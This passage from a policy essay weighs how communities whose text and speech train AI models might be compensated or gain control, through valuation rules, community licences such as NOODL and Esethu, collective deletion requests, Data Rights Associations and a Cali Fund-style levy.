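The calculation is good evidence that developers depend on an enormous amount of work they didn't pay for, but it is a poor guide to what they owe. Many of the writers had other reasons to write, and some were already paid a salary for it. If ten developers each paid the full cost, the writers would be paid ten times over. The calculation also uses the same rate per word for a careless comment and a careful translation.

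Small groups do badly when data is valued by labour cost. The 26 billion words of Norwegian books and newspapers would come to about $56 million, while Whisper's 1,381 hours of Māori audio, at the same wage for each hour of speech, would come to about $5,300. Nobody could replace that audio for so little, and nobody could replace Te Hiku's recordings of native speakers born before 1930 at any price. Replacement cost can therefore be far higher than labour cost, so a group with scarce material should argue for replacement cost.

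The table applies each rule to the vowel example and leaves out the developer's own contribution:

| Rule | First group, alone | First group, when a second has the same pattern | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution, person by person | 0.083 | 0.023 | Developers |
| Marginal contribution of the whole group | 0.909 | 0.043 | Groups that nobody else can replace |
| Shapley value | 0.909 | 0.476 | Groups whose data overlaps with others' |
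| Share of tokens | 0.909 | 0.476 | Whoever produces the most text |
| Replacement cost | Cost of new recordings | Little, if the second group will sell | Groups with scarce material |
| Labour cost | Hours worked × wage | The same | Large groups with a lot of text |

Shapley values and token shares match here only because every speaker supplies one equally useful recording.

### What developers have paid

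Market prices depend mainly on who controls access. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites Google's $60 million licence for data from the discussion site Reddit, signed in 2024. Reddit could sell its users' conversations because it controls the site where they take place. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cites press reports that the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from AI deals and that the picture library Shutterstock had earned $104 million from AI licensing in a year. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) documented deals from 2020 to 2025, some worth hundreds of millions, and found that most pay the original creators nothing.

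The price of data can collapse quickly when a developer can get the data without buying it, even though the data is as useful for training as before. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to 100 million dollars on licences for books. Publishers mostly didn't hold the necessary rights, no organisation could license them for authors collectively, and only one publisher named a price. Meta then confirmed that LibGen, a pirate library, held most of the books it had been negotiating for, and dropped the talks.

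A licence price is decent evidence of the seller's bargaining power but weak evidence of how much the data contributed to a model. A community that keeps its archive closed, as Te Hiku does, can use existing licence deals as a starting point for negotiation. But if a group's text is already in a web crawl, a court that relied on market prices would treat the absence of a deal as proof that the text had no value.

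### The claim that one book adds nothing

Developers often answer demands for payment by pointing out how little any single work matters. Vincent quotes a magazine's account of an expert witness for Meta, who put the effect of one book at less than 0.06% on standard benchmarks, "a meaningless change no different from noise." But in Meta's own ablation, adding science, technology and fiction books improved its Llama model by 4.5% on one benchmark, according to dev.ua (2025). The two figures may not come from comparable tests, but the vowel example would lead one to expect such a contrast, since its recordings matter a great deal together but not individually.

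In the newsletter Data Leverage, Vincent argues that the 0.06% is relevant only if every author acts alone. It is just as unrealistic to assume that everyone who ever wrote anything acts together and so deserves credit for the whole model. Vincent would measure the value of data from economic sectors, groups of firms and interest groups, and holds that the right group size depends on how well creators can coordinate and bargain.

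That is sensible advice for a negotiation, but as an account of what people deserve, it has the unpleasant consequence that a group whose government forbids it to organise would deserve less for the same data. A court or regulator should instead measure the contribution of everyone who shares the pattern, and treat the lack of an organisation as a problem of how to pay out the money.

Developers also object to the administrative burden of licensing. According to The Decoder, Meta told the US Copyright Office that it would be impossible to find and negotiate with the rightholders of material such as online reviews, and that individual deals could cover only a "minuscule fraction" of what its models need. This is a good objection to millions of separate licences, but a weaker one to paying groups, for example through a levy or fund.

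### Substitutes

A developer is in a stronger bargaining position when it could have learned the same thing elsewhere. If a second group supplies the same pattern, the developer loses only 0.043 by doing without the first group's data, and no sensible buyer would pay more than that for it. Similar groups can also undercut one another without meaning to. In Data Leverage's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*, Vincent acknowledges that open data from one group may weaken another group's bargaining power. For example, volunteers who publish a free encyclopaedia in their language do a public service but also make it harder for newspapers in that language to charge developers.

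The reply only partly succeeds as an argument about fairness. The developer could say the same to the second group, and would then have paid the two groups a total of 0.087 for data worth 0.952 together. Both statements would be true, but a court that accepted them one at a time would let the developer keep nearly all the value. The court could avoid this by valuing the two groups' data together and then dividing the result, as the Shapley value does. The first group would still get much less than it would have alone (0.476 instead of 0.909), which seems right, since it is no longer the only source.

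Groups with unusual material are in a stronger position. Sag's *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* discusses a study by Jia and Nagaraj that tested whether models could fill in missing names in passages from 12,916 books. Being in the pirated Books3 collection helped most with less popular titles, probably because the web has fewer reviews and summaries of them. Sag disputes the size of the reported gains, and the test measures knowledge of particular books rather than of shared patterns. Still, local history and regional vocabulary likely have fewer substitutes than ordinary grammar, so a group should probably base its demand on them.

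### Whether useful models are payment enough

Some people think that being able to use the model is contributors' reward. Bergemann and colleagues note that most data companies already compensate their users with free services such as search and email. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious version from OpenAI, in which AI brings "universal prosperity" and creators no longer have to earn a living. Nobody can enforce that promise, and it doesn't help a translator who loses work this year.

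Free access also goes to people regardless of what they contributed. Someone who supplied nothing gets the same model as someone who supplied a lifetime's writing, and Whisper works better for English speakers than for Māori speakers. A group can still gain more from a free model than from its share of the proceeds. By the labour calculation, Māori speakers would receive about 5,300 dollars for their audio, and a free tool that transcribed Māori as accurately as English would surely be worth more to them. A developer could reasonably offer such a tool instead of money if it works well in the group's language and the group wants it.

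## Choosing a remedy

Some developers will offer a group a good free tool because they want its goodwill. The group also needs remedies for developers who offer nothing. Before training, whoever holds the data can withhold it or set conditions. After training, the group can ask the developer to remove the data, bargain over the current model and the next one, or seek a share of a common fund.

### Licences that communities write

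A community licence sets out the terms on which a community lets others use its data. The community needs some control over the data and a person or body entitled to decide on the community's behalf. It doesn't have to prove that the data shaped a model.

Te Hiku Media calls its version a Kaitiakitanga licence, after the Māori word for guardianship. Kukutai (2024) reports that Te Hiku has designed such licences for two apps and for the Papa Reo interface, which one of the apps uses to process speech. Under the *Kaitiakitanga License* from Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, the broadcaster's full name, Te Hiku keeps the guardianship of its transcription tool Kaituhi and treats any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models with the tool as a violation. Without that rule, a company could run its own Māori recordings through Kaituhi and train a competing model on the transcripts. Te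 Hiku calls the licence a work in progress that it will change as it sees fit. That suits a community that can't foresee how companies will use its tools, but a business partner might hesitate to build a product on terms that Te Hiku can rewrite.

Chijioke Okorie, Melissa Omino and colleagues designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) for African language data. They object that an ordinary open licence gives a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights, although only the company has the computers, money and staff to profit from them. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, describes how the licence treats the two differently:

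1. The people who create a dataset decide, ideally together with the community, what benefit they want from users in rich countries.
2. Users in any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income can use and adapt the data for free. They have to credit the creators and share adaptations on the same terms.
3. Users in a high-income country have to provide the benefit before they start. It can be money, access to computers, training or a part in developing the system.

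CIPIT's *NOODL*, a page by one of the project's partners, dates the licence's first use to 2025, for a dataset of Dholuo speech at Maseno University in Kenya. About 5 million people speak Dholuo. The people who made the dataset chose the licence in workshops. As of April 2026, it was the only dataset under NOODL.

The line between countries produces some odd results. Tarkowski criticises the fact that Chinese AI companies owe nothing because the World Bank does not class China as high-income. A Dholuo speaker studying in London would owe a benefit, and so would Te Hiku Media. Tarkowski also finds that the licence gives too little guidance on what counts as a benefit and leaves unclear what a community can do if a company ignores the terms.

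Lelapa AI, a research lab, instead favours African companies. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents the lab's licence for isiXhosa speech from South Africa. Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes. Companies need a separate agreement for commercial use and must pay a fee, which the licensors waive for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if Africans hold the largest share of it. All proceeds must fund new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages, so speakers would earn money by making new recordings, not from royalties on old ones.

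The first dataset has 10 hours of speech from eight people. Rajab and colleagues fine-tuned an existing multilingual model on it, which cut the errors on their test from 35.6 to 31.0 per hundred words. This is a useful gain from so little speech, but a company could get some of it from the about 61 hours of isiXhosa speech that were already public. A high fee would probably send buyers to those recordings.

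Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. The assumptions they state don't seem to support this. If monthly revenue starts at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset and grows by 20% each quarter, the year's revenue comes to about 16% of that cost:

3 months × 1% × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) ≈ 16%

At the original cost per hour, that would pay for less than two more hours of speech. The paper reports no sales, so it is still unclear whether the fees can sustain anything.

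It is also unclear who controls the data. Rajab and colleagues want native-speaking communities to keep ownership, but they describe the dataset's curators as its stewards, and the extracts they publish from the commercial agreement give speakers no vote.

As communities write more licences of their own, their datasets become harder to combine. NOODL and Esethu's non-commercial licence both require anyone who adapts the data to release the result on the same terms. Anyone who merged Dholuo and isiXhosa recordings into one corpus would have to satisfy two conflicting sets of terms. *Open but Incompatible* (Van Gassen, 2026) examines this problem across African-language corpora and offers a checklist for people who want to add to them. The African researchers whom the licences are meant to help often can't pay lawyers to sort out such conflicts, as large companies can.

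### Whether a licence binds a company that scrapes

A licence is a permission, so it can be enforced only against people who accept it or who would be breaking some other law without it. If a company registers, accepts the terms and downloads a dataset, it has made an agreement, and the licensor can sue if the company breaks it. A company that copies the same files from a website where somebody reposted them has made no such agreement, so the licensor would have to rely on some other law.

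To make a claim against that company, the community has to rely on any copyright it owns. If it publishes its archive online in the European Union, it should also reserve its rights, in machine-readable form, against text and data mining. If it owns no copyright, as with many traditional songs, the licence gives it no legal claim against a stranger who finds the text.

A community that wins its case may get damages for the copying but still have no claim over the trained model, because the licence covers only the recordings and texts. If the weights hold only learned patterns, a court that followed the reasoning in *Getty Images v Stability AI* would not treat them as a copy. A share-alike condition probably wouldn't apply to the model either, since a grammar learned from thousands of documents is hard to describe as an adaptation of any of them.

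Controlling access protects a community better than the wording of a licence. Te Hiku stores its recordings itself and can refuse companies access. Hugging Face lets dataset holders require users to request access, and the record of who downloaded the dataset could later help prove where a developer's data came from. A community could also plant a few distinctive passages in its text, repeat each several times, and later check whether a model completes them.

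Licence terms tend to get lost when people copy files. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes how a New Zealand government lab embeds the terms in its images, reports and videos. With Te Hiku's permission, the lab uses the Kaitiakitanga licence by default for cultural content. Embedding the wording prevents accidental misuse and makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know the terms, but it doesn't stop web crawlers from collecting the files.

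### Asking for deletion together

If a developer already has the data, members of a group can ask it to delete their material all at once. This would take four steps:

1. The members find out which documents in the training corpus are theirs.
2. They agree on what to withdraw and send their requests together.
3. The developer removes the documents and either trains the model again or uses machine unlearning, a cheaper adjustment of the finished weights.
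4. Somebody checks the result, ideally against a model that never saw the documents.

The members need the developer's help with the first and last steps. The law supports the third step at most for each member's own personal data, not for a dialect.

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* measures how much more people can achieve by coordinating, which here means knowing what the whole training set contains. Its basic result comes from a very simple model of learning. Suppose a training set has two kinds of example, with about 500 of each, though the exact numbers vary by chance. The two kinds come up equally often in use. The model answers correctly about a kind as long as at least one example of it remains, and guesses between two answers once all of them are gone. The requesters can delete 500 examples.

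- Requesters who know the training set delete the smaller kind. They can remove it completely unless both kinds have more than 500 examples, so they succeed about three quarters of the time.
- Requesters who don't know it have to pick a kind blindly, and they succeed about half the time.
- Success raises the model's error rate by 25 percentage points, because half the questions are about the missing kind and the model gets half of those wrong.

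Coordinated requests therefore produce an average rise of 18.75 points, 1.5 times the 12.5 points without coordination. The gap may be larger in other settings.

In this model, deleting 499 of 500 examples changes nothing. Real models lose an ability more gradually, but in the earlier vowel example the developer lost only 8% of the value when half of the speakers withdrew. A pattern is therefore much harder to remove than a memorised passage. A developer can look for copies of the passage and delete them, but a pattern comes from every document that teaches it, including those by people who never asked for deletion.

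The researchers then ran experiments on a real image classifier, trained on 25,000 small pictures, and had it forget 9,000 of them:

| How the requesters chose the 9,000 pictures | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| No deletion | about 88% |
| At random | 83.2% |
| By estimated contribution, fixed in advance | 81.6% |
| By estimated contribution, recalculated after every 1,000 | 62.7% |

Requesters who know the whole training set and see each new version of the model can evidently do a lot of damage. But few groups will have that much information, and requesters who estimated the contributions from a different sample of pictures did worse than if they had chosen at random. When the developer used an unlearning method called SCRUB, accuracy hardly fell, whichever pictures the requesters chose. The experiments also didn't let the developer collect similar data from somebody else, which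 is an obvious countermeasure.

Timing also limits deletion. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, people can watch how it behaves and ask for deletion later. If it has published the weights, as OpenAI did with Whisper, a request can affect only future versions. Deletion can also expose the people who stay in the data. The paper cites an experiment in which removing the records that were easiest to detect made other records easier to detect.

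The main danger of collective deletion requests for a language community is that they could damage a model the community relies on. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* defines success as making the model worse, and for speakers of a small language that could mean losing their only transcription tool. Collective deletion makes more sense for a restricted ceremonial text, where the community can name the words it wants removed, or for a model used mainly to watch or score the group.

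### Bargaining through an association

A group whose data a developer could easily replace has little to bargain with, however well it organises. Cochrane and colleagues, among them Salomé Viljoen, propose to change this by law. In their August 2026 brief they ask Congress and the US states to create Data Rights Associations, which would work somewhat like trade unions:

1. People join a non-profit association that its members control. A regulator, such as the Federal Trade Commission, certifies it.
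2. The association shows that it has a stake in a company's product. It can do this with 25,000 members who use the product, whose information the company uses or who own copyrighted material. It also qualifies if its members bring the company about $1 million a year, or if it demonstrates significant and sustained harm to a community that represents a larger class of people.
3. The company has to bargain in good faith. It must meet the association, hand over relevant information and leave the disputed terms alone in the meantime.
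4. If they can't agree, each side submits a final offer and a neutral panel chooses between them.
5. The result binds both sides. The company has to extend protections that could apply to everyone to non-members too, while payments can go to members alone.

The panel must choose one side's offer without changing it, so an extreme offer will probably lose and both sides have a reason to be moderate. This matters more for learned patterns than for most things people bargain over. An association of 25,000 of the 5 million Dholuo speakers would have almost no power in an ordinary negotiation, but the panel could still impose the association's offer.

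Members have a right to fair representation. The association's officers would owe them duties of care, loyalty and disclosure, and members could sue over a breach or leave for another association. An association represents only the people who joined it, unlike a consent assembly.

Anonymous and aggregate data would count. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill, covered only information that could reasonably be linked to a person or device. Cochrane and colleagues would extend coverage to information that reveals a pattern or trait of a group "regardless of whether individual identities are known". That would seem to include what a model learns about how Meitei speakers talk and the contents of nurses' shift notes with the names removed. Of these remedies, this is the clearest attempt to close the gap in data protection law.

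The tentative definition of who can join is narrower in one respect, because the company must have made the product at least partly from personal, sensitive or non-public information. Someone who supplied nothing can join if such a product affects them, so Ben, whom the police detained because of another man's tattoo, could probably be a member. But a speaker who has never written anything online might not qualify if a developer's model learned the language entirely from public web pages, unless that speaker also uses the product.

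A language community of 3,000 speakers can't meet the 25,000-member threshold, so it would have to prove harm or join with others. Cochrane and colleagues allow coalitions, in which a majority could approve a joint offer. To protect small associations, two thirds of the associations in any size class could block it. That is a more concrete safeguard for minorities than Viljoen's earlier work offers. The brief's tentative list of bodies that could join doesn't include tribal governments, although a tribe might reasonably object to joining as one interest group among many.

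Associations could also sue each other. If Adam's association let a company use its members' tattoos and this unreasonably harmed members of Ben's, his association could ask a court to stop the use. This would address the horizontal relation between the two men, but it could let one cautious association hold up agreements that many others want.

Certification would not require proof that the members' data shaped a model. But when the association asks for money, the panel would need evidence of this, such as an ablation, because Cochrane and colleagues want compensation in proportion to what each person contributed. The panel would also have to choose among accounting rules that produce very different results.

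They also want companies to prove that they keep to the terms, such as through cryptographic evidence of which data went into which model. In one example, a platform agrees with an association not to train AI companions on members' conversations, and auditors confirm that the conversations are missing from the training data. The audit could show that the records weren't used, but not that the companions hadn't learned how people like the members talk about love.

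Nobody has tried these associations, but the brief compares them to farmers' cooperatives, which Congress allowed to bargain jointly in 1922, and to the organisations that collect performers' royalties. Facebook's experience is less encouraging. It let users vote on its data policies from 2009 but ended the scheme in 2012 because few took part. Cochrane and colleagues blame the design, since users could only accept or reject Facebook's proposals. That is plausible, but people may also care less about such decisions than reformers hope. The brief recommends software that enrols people automatically, which would make it easy to reach 25,000 members without showing that any of them had thought about it.

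### Paying into a common fund

A developer can also pay without anyone working out how much each group's data contributed. The closest existing example comes from biology, where companies that develop drugs, seeds or cosmetics can often work from digital sequence information, mainly genetic sequences in public databases, without handling the plant or animal. A product may draw on so many sequences that no one can realistically work out how much each country or community contributed.

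The parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity set up the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. According to the fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), a company that uses sequence information should contribute if its three-year averages exceed two of these three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The indicative rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. At least half of the money goes to Indigenous peoples and local communities, for needs they identify themselves.

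A company with a profit margin of 10% pays the same amount at either rate. A company with a lower margin pays less under the profit option, and one that makes a loss pays nothing. This would matter for AI because a developer can have very large sales and no profit. Anyone who copies the scheme should base it on revenue.

The Cali Fund has raised almost no money, because contributions are voluntary. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading* reports that the first contribution came from a British start-up and was barely $1,000. By 20 October 2026 the total had reached $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). One company just over the sales threshold would owe $50,000 a year at the 0.1% rate, about seven times what the fund has collected. Each company has good reason to wait for the others, since it can use the sequences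 whether or not it pays.

Governments met in Yerevan in October 2026 to discuss the fund. The meeting's president submitted a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, which reaffirms both rates and leaves a study of them to a later meeting. It would set up a working group, and it invites views on what "direct and indirect use" of sequence information means. An AI levy would also need to define indirect use. A law firm that uses a chatbot benefits indirectly from everyone's writing, so somebody would have to decide whether the firm pays or only the developer does.

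The fund's experience is strong evidence against voluntary payment, but it says much less about a compulsory levy. The sums are easy to work out. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, according to Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (December 2026). At the Cali Fund's rate the company would pay

0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million a year

That is about 0.6 US cents for each of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. At that rate, OpenAI would need 30 years to pay as much as Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a single settlement. Even a rate of 1% would yield only about six cents a person. A levy of this size is pointless as a payment to individuals.

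The levy could still pay for things that groups need. Divided equally among some 8,000 languages, $50 million comes to $6,250 each. At the $3.85 an hour that Kandpal and Raffel used to price training text, this would pay for about 1,600 hours of work. In Zolkepli's experiments, an average of 98 minutes of speech per language was enough to reduce errors sharply. Alternatively, most of the money could go to the few hundred languages that current models handle worst. The levy would then mainly be a way to make the next models serve people whom developers neglect, rather than a payment for past data.

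A levy requires no proof of influence, but somebody has to decide how to divide the money. The Cali Fund has not settled this, and an expert group has been working on a method. Paying through governments or registered organisations could leave out groups that can't organise freely. A fund could avoid part of this problem by paying for specific work, such as recordings or error tests, and letting speakers inside or outside the country apply.

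Two governments have considered payment rules for copyrighted training data that would also avoid tracing. In December 2025 a committee at India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, owners could not refuse, and developers would pay royalties once they made money from their models. A government-appointed panel would set the rate, and a single body would collect and distribute the money. In the same month, a draft action plan from South Korea's presidential AI committee suggested letting developers use copyrighted works first and compensate the owners afterwards. Creators' organisations objected.

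Newspapers and novelists might do reasonably well out of such a scheme, because they would get paid without having to show that a model had memorised or depended on their work. It would do little for a language community, which seldom has a copyright owner the collecting body could pay. The Indian proposal would also take away the owner's right to refuse, which for Te Hiku is the point of having a licence. But the proposal covers only works that a developer can lawfully access, so a community in India could still protect an archive by never publishing it.

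### Matching the remedy to the claim

| Remedy | Ground of claim it suits | Evidence the group needs | Risk that withdrawal leaves the group worse represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community licence | Self-determination, or contribution if the licence asks for a fee | Control of the data and authority to license it | High if developers refuse the terms and good data is scarce |
| Collective deletion | Self-determination, and members' rights over their own records | Which documents belong to the members, and a test of the new model | Highest, since success means that the model knows less about the group |
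| Data Rights Association | Shared stakes, or contribution | Enough members or proof of harm, and an estimate of influence if it asks for payment | Moderate, since the terms can include better service |
| Levy and common fund | Contribution by everyone together | None about influence, but a fair way to divide the money | Low, since nobody withdraws anything |
| Mandatory licence | Contribution by copyright owners | Ownership of particular works | Low, since owners can't withdraw |

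The risk in the last column depends on what developers would use instead. Among the state media in English web crawls, publishers' opt-outs have already increased the share from outlets that governments control. Before refusing, a community should find out what other data exists in its language and test a model trained on it. A fixed term also reduces the risk, because the community can refuse for two years, see what developers do and decide again.

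Some groups should combine remedies. Text by Meitei speakers is already on the web, so a licence on it would come too late, and mass deletion would probably give them a worse model. But if a levy paid for new recordings of the language, an association of speakers could keep these behind a request form and license them on its own terms. The speakers would get the money without having to prove that their data influenced a model, and they would control data that developers want.

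Where the nurses' union can already bargain with the hospitals over the software, it would need something like a Data Rights Association only to bargain with the developer, which doesn't employ its members.

These remedies work badly for a group whose complaint is about text that other people wrote. If an association of Uyghurs abroad finds that a model repeats the Chinese government's account of their region, it can't license or delete articles it doesn't own, and a payment wouldn't change the model's answers. The rule on sustained harm might get a Data Rights Association into negotiations, where it could ask the developer to reduce the share of state-controlled text and add other sources. Without such a law, the association can test the model itself, publish the results and ask a regulator to make the developer disclose its sources.
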